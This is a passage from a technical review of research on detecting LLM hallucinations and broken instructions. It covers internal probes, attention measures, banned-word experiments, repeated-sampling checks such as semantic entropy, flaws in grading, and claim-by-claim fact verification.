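These signals respond to the name, not to the claim about it. In the trial summary, a well-known drug could activate the "known" signal while the model makes up its approval in Japan. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also searched for a direction that separates correct from wrong answers. The best one in an earlier model, Gemma 2B, had an AUROC of 0.73 when read just before the answer starts, though this result is only a correlation. In ordinary text, the direction was active on sentences about missing information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

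### Errors about facts that the model has learned

Some hallucinations concern facts that a model reproduces correctly in other contexts. For example, a prompt asks for a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars, and offers Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, propose that the words of a prompt activate competing associations from training, which they call keys, and that the stronger key decides the answer. In their model,

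P(right) / P(wrong) ∝ [π(k_r) / π(k_w)] × [P(q | k_r) / P(q | k_w)].

Here k_r and k_w are the keys that lead to the right and wrong answers, and π is how common each key was in training. The second ratio compares how well the question q fits each key. If the wrong key was four times as common and the question fits the right key only twice as well, the wrong answer is twice as likely as the right one, other things being equal.

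One experiment replaced the input vector for a single keyword with the average over all words. This shifted the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities by an average of 0.45 where the model had been wrong and 0.50 where it had been right. Single words therefore affect the choice, but correct answers depend on them just as much as wrong ones. The two groups differed more in how often keywords conflicted. In wrong responses, 19% of keyword pairs pushed the model towards opposite answers, compared with 14% in correct responses.

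In a second experiment, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and continued training three models on facts about them, varying how much more often a shared fact appeared with one person than with the other. As the imbalance grew, so did each model's preference for the person who appeared with the fact more often. This preference rose from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3 but only from 0.00 to 0.06 in Llama-3.2. Frequency in training can therefore shift a model's answers, but an experiment on fictional people can't establish whether it caused the errors about real musicians and scientists.

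Tong and colleagues also built a detector based on this account. It neutralises each keyword in turn, removes an influential one from the prompt, and retests the rest. Removing a misleading keyword behind a wrong answer should let another clue determine the answer, whereas removing the main support for a right answer should leave the model uncertain. A classifier trained on labelled answers distinguishes the two patterns.

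With Llama-3.1-8B, the detector had an AUROC of 0.91 on questions about scientists for which a separate test had confirmed that the model had the facts, and 0.79 on the full set. Its AUROC was only 0.75 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where an error may develop over many steps. These results fit the theory. The AUROC of 0.95 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fits less well, because Tong and colleagues attribute only 11% of the errors there to distraction by a competing association. The detector probably picks up something besides this distraction.

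### Attention to the words of a constraint

Researchers studying broken instructions have measured how much attention a model gives to the words that state a constraint. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' direct answers with answers they gave after writing out their reasoning. Reasoning usually made the models worse at following instructions. On IFEval, which tests constraints that a program can verify, Llama-3-8B met 75% of the constraints without reasoning and 59% with it.

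To look for a reason, Li and colleagues defined constraint attention at one layer and one step of generation as

α = (1/|C|) Σ a_j, summed over the tokens j in C,

where C is the set of prompt tokens that state constraints and a_j is the attention weight on token j, averaged over the layer's heads. They then averaged α over the tokens of the final answer, leaving out the reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, constraint attention was usually lower when reasoning came first. It fell further in cases where reasoning had made the answer worse than in cases where reasoning had helped.

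*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* appears to find the reverse. Its experiments take problems that a model has already solved, add constraints that the model's solution already satisfies, and pose the problems again. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 91% of them the second time. On mathematics problems, seven models gave more attention to the constraint in failed answers than in successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end of the text.

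The two findings are compatible because they measure different kinds of failure. Li and colleagues counted violated constraints, whereas the later paper counted wrong solutions, whether or not they met the constraints. A model might well break a word limit when it gives the limit too little attention, and make algebra mistakes when it gives the limit too much.

They also measured attention differently. The later paper takes the smallest set of tokens that together receive half of a head's attention, finds the constraint's share of that set, and divides it by the constraint's share of all the text so far. It averages the result over the heads of the last four layers. If a prompt has 100 tokens, 20 of them in the constraint, and attention is equal across all of them, Li and colleagues' measure is 0.01 and the later paper's is 1. If the model then writes 900 more tokens, and the constraint receives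 10% of the total attention with the rest spread evenly, Li and colleagues' measure halves to 0.005, while the later paper's rises to about 2.2.

Because attention weights add up to one, adding reasoning tokens can by itself lower the first measure. This effect alone is unlikely to explain the broken constraints, since Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the length of the reasoning and how well models followed instructions. Both attention findings are correlations. To show that attention caused either failure, researchers would have to change the attention weights and see whether the answers improved.

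### Why a ban on a word can fail

A ban on a word usually has to mention the word, and this can backfire. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious single-word answer, such as the capital of France. Each prompt came in two versions, one of which added a sentence forbidding that answer. Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt under the ban and related violations to P₀, the probability of the word without the ban:

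P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀)).

The formula gives about 5% when P₀ is zero and 45% when it is one. The observed rates were 5% for words with a P₀ below 0.2 and 44% for words at 0.8 or above. Individual prompts varied widely around the formula's curve.

For the most likely words, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in prompts where it worked and only 0.19 in prompts where it failed. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of all failures and 13% of successes, or about one prompt in six overall. Some of these increases may have been tiny, but in the 62 failures where the word had been unlikely to begin with, the ban raised its probability by an average of 0.41.

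The two versions of a prompt differed only in the sentence with the ban, so that sentence must have caused the increases. Rana did not test bans that avoid the word, such as "do not mention any cities", so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of naming the word from that of the rest of the sentence. Naming the word is the obvious explanation, because a word that appears in the prompt becomes easier to repeat.

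Rana also traced where in the model the outcome is decided, using the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. The forbidden word's probability stayed near zero until layer 22, in a model with layers numbered 0 to 27. In the final layers, the feed-forward networks pushed towards the word and attention pushed against it. When the ban failed, the push towards the word was stronger and the push against it was weaker.

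These are correlations, so Rana followed them with activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding one from another. Rana put states from the run without the ban into the run with it, which had almost no effect before layer 18. At layer 26, the replacement raised the word's probability by 0.24 where the ban had worked, and at layer 24 it lowered the probability by 0.15 where the ban had failed. The ban's effect therefore passes through these late layers, whether it suppresses the word or promotes it. The largest change, 0.38 at layer 27, is less informative because replacing the final hidden state reproduces the probabilities of the run without the ban.

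Attention to the forbidden word did not help predict failure. The model attended more to the word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. Rana's first version of the paper lacked this comparison and had several other errors. Rana corrected these problems in the current version and reran all the experiments. The results cover one model and one-word answers. They are more useful for writing prompts than for checking output, since a simple search finds a forbidden word regardless of why the model used it.

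### How a probe works

A false claim is harder to search for, and here a correlation inside the model can be useful even if nobody understands its cause. The simplest probe is linear. It computes

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where h is the hidden state of a token at a chosen layer, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The result p is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a hallucination. If w · h + b came to 1.2 for the token "412" in the trial summary, p would be about 0.77.

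Running a probe takes very little computation. A hidden state in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe adds 8,192 multiplications per token to the roughly 70 billion the model already performs. More elaborate probes are also fast. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained five probes that read all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B. The model took 4.3 seconds to write an answer, and the probes took 1 to 7 milliseconds to score it.

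Using a probe requires no reference answer, but training one requires labeled examples, and labeling them takes the most effort. Salehmohamed and colleagues used SQuAD v2, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that the passages don't answer. A judge model read the passage, the question and the output, and decided whether the passage supported the output.

On 5,000 held-out questions, the simplest probe, which averages all the hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.74. The best one, which compares tokens within each layer and then compares the layers, reached 0.86. The same automatic procedure produced the labels for these questions and for the training data, so a probe could score higher by reproducing the procedure's mistakes.

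### Probes on long answers

Short answers are easier to label than long text that mixes true and false details. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by labelling individual names, dates, citations and similar items. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each item and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The last two both counted as hallucinated, so that label is closer in meaning to "unsupported" than to "false".

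A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In texts with planted errors, the procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered items. Mistakes at this rate limit what the probe can learn and how far its test scores can be trusted.

The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Each item's score is the highest among its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable components to the model's layers. Unlike a linear probe, these components can alter what the model writes, although an extra penalty in training kept the change close to zero.

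The table below shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The first three numeric columns are AUROCs, and the last is the share of hallucinated items that the LoRA probe found while wrongly flagging 10% of sound ones.

| Test data | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Recall of LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact: long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench: long medical answers, not used in training | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
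| TriviaQA: short answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH: mathematics problems, not used in training | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

Internal signals have the greatest advantage on persistent errors, which comparing repeated answers cannot reveal. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, however, a simple measure of the spread of next-token probabilities did better than the linear probe on TriviaQA (0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy slightly outperformed the probe on MATH.

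A probe with 72% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has low precision when errors are rare. If 5% of the items in a text are hallucinated, the LoRA probe would flag 36 of the 50 hallucinated items in every 1,000, along with 95 sound ones, a precision of 27%. Obeso and colleagues consider this performance insufficient for high-stakes use. They also tried stopping the model and substituting an abstention whenever a token's score passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

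Some errors lie in the relation between items, each of which is real. For example, a sentence may name a real drug and a real country but wrongly claim that the country approved the drug. The labelling procedure sometimes marked whole phrases in such cases, so the probe learned a little about them. It did not learn to compare an answer with a supplied document, so there is no particular reason to expect it to flag a report that gives 214 patients where the summary gives 412.

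### Unfamiliar data and other models

A probe might learn the quirks of its training set instead of general signs of error. The scores on HealthBench and MATH are evidence against this for Obeso and colleagues' probes, especially those on MATH, which has no names or dates to mark. Performance still depended on the length of the training answers. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of specialised probes on short answers, but probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 below specialised probes on long ones. Many published probes were trained on short trivia answers, so their scores may be a poor guide to how well they would work on a long report.

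Tong and colleagues obtained much worse results with existing probes. SAPLMA, which also reads hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.66 on their full set of questions about scientists and 0.61 when they applied it unchanged to athletes, musicians and buildings. Their own keyword detector reached 0.93 on the new subjects. SAPLMA's AUROC fell by only 0.05 with the change of subject, so most of its weakness was already present on the questions about scientists. Many of the errors on those questions involve facts that the model has learned, and its hidden states may look much the same whether or not it goes on to use those facts correctly.

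Salehmohamed and colleagues warn that a probe for one model may not work on another without retraining, because hidden states differ between architectures. Obeso and colleagues avoided this problem by running one model's answers through a second model and applying the second model's probe. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the second model's own answers, so the probes cannot depend mainly on uncertainty internal to the model that wrote the text. They seem to measure how plausible a statement is based on what the model processing it has learned, which would also explain why probes on larger models did better.

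Users of commercial models usually cannot see the weights, so they can't add a direction to the hidden states, measure constraint attention or patch layers. They also can't use Tong and colleagues' detector, which needs the model's word representations and answer probabilities. But they can run the finished text through an open model with a probe attached, which takes one extra pass. They can also estimate how likely the model is to break a ban on a word by asking the question several times without the ban and counting how often the word appears.

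## Experiments that compare a model's repeated answers

A user can send a model the same prompt several times and compare the replies without labelled examples, source documents or access to the model's internals. The comparison is informative if a model gives the same answer each time when it has good information about a question, and different answers when it doesn't. As the mathematics of such checks shows, the comparison cannot distinguish a repeated error from a repeated correct answer, so its value depends on how many errors change between attempts, which only experiments can determine.

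### Sampling, grouping and scoring

Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT in 2023. It generates several more responses from the same prompt and checks whether they support or contradict each sentence of the main response. One version uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose the trial summary gives 412 patients, four of five new summaries give 214, and the fifth gives 412. If the NLI model puts the probability of contradiction at 90% for those four and 10% for the fifth, the score is the average, 74%, which is a strong warning. If the new summaries don't mention Japan, nothing contradicts the claim about approval there, so the score will miss it unless it also counts a lack of support.

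A cheaper approach is to count words. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2026) includes a module that pools the main response with the samples and estimates the probability of each word t as

p(t) = (count(t) + 1) / (total words + distinct words).

If the pool consists of seven answers of "214" and four of "412", the probability of "412" is 5/13, or 0.38, and that of "214" is 0.62. The module then adds the probabilities of words with nearly the same meaning and treats improbable words as suspicious. The result is easy to inspect, but a word count can barely distinguish "approved" from "not approved".

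Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers at a temperature of 1 and group whole answers by meaning. Two answers belong together only if a language model judges that each entails the other, given the question. Each new answer joins a group if it matches the group's first member, and otherwise starts a new group. They then calculate the entropy with the formula given earlier, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers split into groups of six, three and one, the terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, and H is about 0.90. If all ten answers are identical, H is 0, even if they are wrong.

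The original version weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to the answers in it. The version above needs only the text, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available, and it performed about as well.

Grouping answers requires judging which differences matter. When Farquhar and colleagues asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

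### The first large test of semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. They withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when given them. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, and a classifier trained on the model's hidden states both averaged 0.69. P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether the chosen answer is true after showing it its own sampled answers, averaged 0.70.

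The test included all wrong answers, even those the model gives repeatedly, which semantic entropy is not designed to find. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard 0.79 as a lower bound on how well it detects errors that vary between answers. They also infer that such errors made up a large share of the total, because semantic entropy, which can find only those, did better than methods that could in principle find others. That inference is reasonable for the models tested, the largest of which was Llama 2 70B, but newer models may have a different mix of errors.

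### A check with only two answers

Kalai and colleagues tested the smallest possible version of this comparison, with two answers per question, on four much stronger models using the 4,326 short questions in SimpleQA. After answering a question twice, each model received the question with both answers and judged whether they were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know".

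The table shows results for prompts that did not mention a scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores by subtraction, so they may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

| Model | Right, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after | No answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
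| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and one third from Claude Opus 4.5. Between 66% and 81% of the answers it removed were wrong. It may have removed a smaller share of Claude's wrong answers because Claude had already declined a third of the questions, possibly including many on which its guesses would have varied.

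An example shows why accuracy also falls. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and two different wrong answers 30% and 10% of the time. Two independent attempts are both right with probability 0.36 and give the same wrong answer with probability 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. The check cuts errors from 40% to 10%, but it also cuts right answers from 60% to 36%. In general, if the chance of a right answer is q, the check lowers it to q², unless q is 0 or 1.

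Ordinary grading counts only right answers, so the check lowered all four models' scores. With a penalty of one point per error, the check raised all four scores. GPT-5's average score per question, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

The check no longer lowered scores once the prompt stated the scoring rule. But when errors carried no penalty, Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. That result supports their argument about incentives, but it is evidence for a different technique from the one in the table.

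### Errors that every sample repeats

The two-answer check misses wrong answers when both attempts agree. Some of those answers would change on a third or tenth attempt. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that persist across many more attempts. They took a model's greedy answer, sampled 15 others at a temperature of 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

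They counted such errors in nine versions of Qwen and Llama, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models in these families grow, comparing answers therefore misses a larger share of their remaining errors.

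Tan and colleagues built test sets in which the wrong answers were either all self-consistent or all varying, to see how well detectors handle each kind. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
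| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same kind of questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition, since unanimous answers always score zero. The drop in the other methods is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. A model that repeats an error usually also gives it a high probability and tends to judge it true when asked.

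Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends on the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives a one-token wrong answer a probability of 90% and one alternative the remaining 10%. All 15 samples would then repeat the error about 21% of the time. At 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to almost 99%, and all 15 samples would repeat it about 83% of the time. Some of the errors in the right-hand column would probably have varied at the higher temperature that Farquhar and colleagues used.

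Different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore ran each answer through a second model and combined probes on both models, which raised the range for self-consistent errors to 0.81–0.93.

*HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on how well the answers match the question as well as each other. This might catch a model that keeps giving the same irrelevant answer, but it is less likely to help with a plausible wrong date. The "over 90%" reported in the paper is the classifier's average confidence in its verdicts, not the share that were correct.

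### Rephrasing the question

Repeating a prompt word for word can miss errors that depend on its wording. Kim and colleagues therefore also varied the question, using a language model to write 30 paraphrases of each one. They checked that the paraphrases added no hints, then combined them with several instructions and five sampling settings. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

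They sorted the questions that a model got wrong in their original form into three groups:

- **Sometimes right** (their "semantic illusions"): at least one variation produced the correct answer.
- **Doubtful:** no variation produced the correct answer, and the model expressed uncertainty at least once.
- **Never right** (their "confabulations"): every variation produced a confident wrong answer.

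Sorting the questions requires the correct answers, but the detectors under test had no access to them. About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as all 30. "Sometimes" could mean rarely. For a typical question in the first group, Gemma answered only 17% of the variations correctly and Llama 13%, so a user who rephrased such a question once would usually get another wrong answer.

The split between these groups depended heavily on whether the instructions allowed the model to decline. With three instructions that asked only for an answer, 62% of the wrong answers fell in the first group, 2% in the doubtful group and 36% in the never-right group. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction to write "I don't know" if uncertain, the shares became 64%, 32% and 4%. Most of the errors originally in the never-right group were therefore on questions where the model would express doubt if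 the prompt asked for it. Anyone who controls the prompt can easily try this instruction before sampling repeated answers.

Kim and colleagues then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the original questions. The table gives the average results for the seven methods that estimate uncertainty.

| Measure | Allowed to say "I don't know"? | Sometimes right | Doubtful | Never right |
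|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score, 0 to 1 | No | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Hallucination score, 0 to 1 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Share missed | No | 35.6% | 22.9% | 34.2% |
| Share missed | Yes | 35.9% | 30.8% | 50.4% |

The seven detectors gave their highest scores to the doubtful group. When the model was allowed to decline to answer, they missed half of the never-right errors that remained. Kim and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly detect expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination, and that they do worst on the errors that matter most.

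The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks. A question was labeled doubtful if the model admitted doubt under any of the variations, but the detectors scored only the answer to the original question, which may have been confident and false. The doubtful group grew from 2% to 32% when one instruction was added, so the model had probably given only confident wrong answers to most of the group's questions under the other instructions. By the definition used here, a detector succeeds when it gives such an answer a high score.

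The 50.4% figure varied widely between the seven methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points, and only three of them compare sampled outputs. It also covers few errors. Out of 100 wrong answers, about four would be never-right errors, and the average detector would miss two of them. It would also miss about 23 of the 64 errors in the first group, so most of the missed hallucinations would be ones that some rewording could have corrected.

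Never-right errors are also not always self-consistent. A model might give a different wrong date each time, and comparing its answers would then reveal the error. This may be why, before the model could decline, the detectors missed slightly fewer never-right errors than errors in the first group.

Kim and colleagues did find a large and consistent difference in how easily errors can be corrected. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the errors they flagged in the first group but only 2 to 4% of the never-right ones. But both models are small by current standards and every question had a short factual answer, so the proportions could be quite different for a large model or a long report.

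### When the grading is wrong

All these tests depend on knowing which answers were wrong, and researchers have often judged this poorly. Many used ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. They commonly counted any answer that scored below 0.3 as a hallucination.

This rule penalises full sentences. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", one word in six matches. The score is 2 × 1 / (6 + 1), or 0.29, so the rule labels a correct answer a hallucination. It does the same to any answer longer than five words when the reference is a single word.

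In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) compared three people's verdicts on 200 answers with those of ROUGE and of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, acting as a judge. Both automatic methods caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. But people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of the judge's. Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both probably do better on an ordinary sample.

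They then tested six detectors using the judge's labels instead of ROUGE's. The score changed most for perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the words of its answer. Its AUROC on one model's answers to Google search questions fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The paper reports a drop of 45.9%, calculated by dividing the difference by the new score. Relative to the old score, the drop is 31%.

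Semantic entropy's scores declined less in the re-evaluation. Its average over three sets of questions fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral 7B and rose from 0.75 to 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B. With the judge's labels, it had the highest average of the six detectors on both models. The re-evaluation therefore removes much of the evidence for some rival methods but only slightly weakens the evidence for semantic entropy.

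The mean and standard deviation of answer length often did as well as semantic entropy or better. ROUGE may explain part of this, because if it counts long answers as errors, any detector that responds to length will look good. When Janiak and colleagues showed the models five examples of the expected answer format, the gap between the two kinds of grading shrank for most detectors, which fits that explanation. But a model might also write longer answers when it has no good one, which would make length a real but crude warning sign. Anyone who tests a new detector should include answer length as a baseline.

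### Sixteen detectors under the same conditions

Published scores for different detectors usually come from different models, prompts and sampling settings. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same responses to 17 datasets, using four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Methods that compare answers all used the same five samples. GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses using reference answers, and the researchers excluded abstentions from the scoring.

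The table shows AUROCs for three of the detectors. In each cell, the first number is for Llama 3.1 8B and the second for Qwen3-14B.

| Task | Perplexity (one answer) | SelfCheckGPT with NLI | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.76, 0.67 | 0.74, 0.63 | 0.63, 0.59 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.71, 0.74 | 0.71, 0.70 | 0.51, 0.58 |
| Summaries | 0.64, 0.54 | 0.64, 0.59 | 0.52, 0.52 |
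| School mathematics | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.51, 0.62 |

On questions, perplexity did better than both sampling methods for all four models, although it needs only one answer. On summaries, semantic entropy did close to no better than guessing. These results conflict with those of Janiak and colleagues, who found that semantic entropy did better than perplexity on the same Llama model. Janiak and colleagues used ten samples and counted refusals as hallucinations, whereas Li and colleagues excluded refusals. The question sets also differ, as OpenHalDet includes multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied passage. Neither study shows which of these differences explains the conflict.

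No detector was best in every setting. On Llama 3.2 3B, a plain measure of word overlap between samples averaged 0.69 across the benchmark, slightly above the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT at 0.68. Both did much better than asking the model to state its confidence, which averaged 0.58. For a small model, comparing answers is therefore more informative than asking for its confidence, but more elaborate comparisons do not reliably improve results enough to justify their complexity. Scores also vary so much between models and tasks that users should test a detector on labelled examples of their intended use before relying on it.

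### From short answers to long texts

Semantic entropy probably performs poorly on summaries because two accurate summaries of the same report may include different details. Neither summary then entails the other, so they are placed in separate groups, and the entropy is high for good and bad summaries alike. Worked solutions to a mathematics problem can differ in the same way while reaching the same result.

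Farquhar and colleagues had anticipated this problem and proposed a solution for long texts. A language model splits the text into claims and, for each claim, writes questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three times without seeing the claim. The claim's score is the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the claim, averaged over the questions.

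For the trial summary, the claim "412 patients" might lead to the question "How many patients did the trial enrol?" If the model consults the report again and answers 214 three times, the four answers, including the original 412, form groups of three and one, and the entropy is 0.56. If it answers 412 every time, the entropy is 0 and the claim passes. The wording of the question also matters. "Where has the drug been approved?" could expose the invented Japanese approval, whereas "Which Asian country has approved the drug?" presupposes that one has.

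Farquhar and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and labelled 150 claims by hand. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either P(True) or asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly more accurate only once the methods had discarded the most doubtful fifth of the claims. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and all the claims were about people. In Obeso and colleagues' results for Llama 3.3 70B, semantic entropy did worse on long answers than on short trivia answers.

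SelfCheckGPT suits long texts better because it scores individual sentences and doesn't require whole responses to match. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) cites a score of 0.93 for it, but this is the area under the precision–recall curve, which cannot be compared with an AUROC. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, but its area under the precision–recall curve equals the share of test sentences that are false, so it would score 0.7 on a test where 70% are false.

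Disagreement between samples is also of little use for finding broken instructions. Ten summaries could agree on every fact and all exceed a 60-word limit.

### What the extra answers cost

Generating ten short answers for a check takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, and the answers must then be compared. Under Farquhar and colleagues' grouping rule, this takes nine comparisons if all ten answers agree and 45 if they all differ. Each comparison tests entailment in both directions, so a check can require up to 90 calls to a second model, although these are short and a small model can handle them.

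Longer texts take more computation to check. If a biography contains seven claims, and the system writes three questions about each claim and answers each question three times, it must generate 63 further answers.

The two-answer check is much cheaper, but its cost is still noticeable with reasoning models. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 testing four models on 4,326 questions with five versions of the prompt, or about three cents for each pair of answers, including the judging. That is trivial for a company that summarises a few trial reports a day, but it adds up to a substantial cost for a service that answers millions of questions. Marín has such services in mind and considers repeated sampling impractical at scale.

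Li and colleagues found that methods based on repeated answers consistently required more computation than those that reuse a single answer, and that they improved detection on only some tasks. Some of this extra computation can be avoided. SEP, one of the detectors they compared, is a probe that learns to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of one answer, so it needs repeated samples only for training. On questions, SEP scored 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, well above semantic entropy itself, but both scored 0.66 for Llama 3.2 3B.

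## Experiments with a second model checking factual claims

If a model wrongly writes "412 patients" every time it summarizes a trial, comparing one summary with the trial report will reveal the error, but comparing the summaries with each other will not. A second language model can check a summary against the report in seconds. It usually checks each claim separately, because a single verdict on a summary with four correct claims and one wrong one would not identify the error.

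### From a text to a list of verdicts

Sewon Min and colleagues established the basic method in 2023 with FActScore, which splits a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and reports the share that the evidence supports. In SAFE (2024), as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, a language model splits the response into facts, writes web searches for each one and judges it from the results. In *TriQua* (2026), Liu, Thoma and Rettinger call this approach "decompose-then-verify" and regard it as the dominant one for long texts. Newer systems keep the approach but change particular steps.

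Suppose the trial summary contains the sentence "It enrolled 412 adults in 2023, and the drug now has approval in Japan." A model first splits this into three claims, about the number of patients, the year and the approval. Each claim then has to make sense alone, because a search engine can do little with "It enrolled 412 adults". The model therefore replaces "it" with a description of the trial from the rest of the summary or the user's request. The ban on naming the sponsor makes this harder, because the name would help identify the trial.

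Systems differ in how much context they restore. SAFE resolves pronouns and vague references, DnDScore (2025) tries to distinguish people or things that share a name, and VeriScore (2024) keeps times and places. VeriScore also leaves out unverifiable text. *DecMetrics* (2025) explains that treating examples and hypothetical cases as claims unfairly lowers a model's score.

The next step is to gather evidence from the supplied document, a database or the web. FaStFact, another successor to SAFE, searches only for claims that the model can't already judge with confidence, and it reads longer passages because search snippets often contain too little information. A judge model then receives each claim with its evidence and labels the claim supported, contradicted or neither. With the trial report as evidence, the year is supported, the figure of 412 patients is contradicted, and the approval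 is neither. The usual score is the share of supported claims, here one in three.

Splitting a sentence into claims can remove context that a claim needs. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The shortened claim "France has a population of 64.5 million" could fail against a source that includes the overseas departments. VeriScore keeps the whole sentence as one claim, so a wrong year would make all of it false. TriQua stores the core statement as one unit and attaches the date and the exclusion as qualifiers that count as one unit each, so a wrong year would leave two of the three units correct.

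Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested this on 157 ChatGPT biographies in which people had labelled every fact. With the largest Qwen model as judge, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore and 8.5 for RefChecker, which breaks everything into simple three-part statements. TriQua had the smallest error with all five judge models tested, but the three methods' errors were within a percentage point of each other, even though they split text in very different ways. All three methods rank biographies well, but their scores for individual biographies are rather imprecise.

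### Omissions and splitting errors

A support score covers only the claims a text makes, so omissions do not lower it. Suppose a summary makes five claims and three are supported, for a score of 60%. Deleting the two unsupported claims would raise the score to 100%, and so would deleting everything except one supported claim. If the source report states that a fifth of the patients stopped treatment because of side effects and the summary leaves this out, the score does not change.

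SAFE addresses brevity by setting a target number of facts, K. With S supported claims out of n, it computes

precision P = S/n, recall R = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R).

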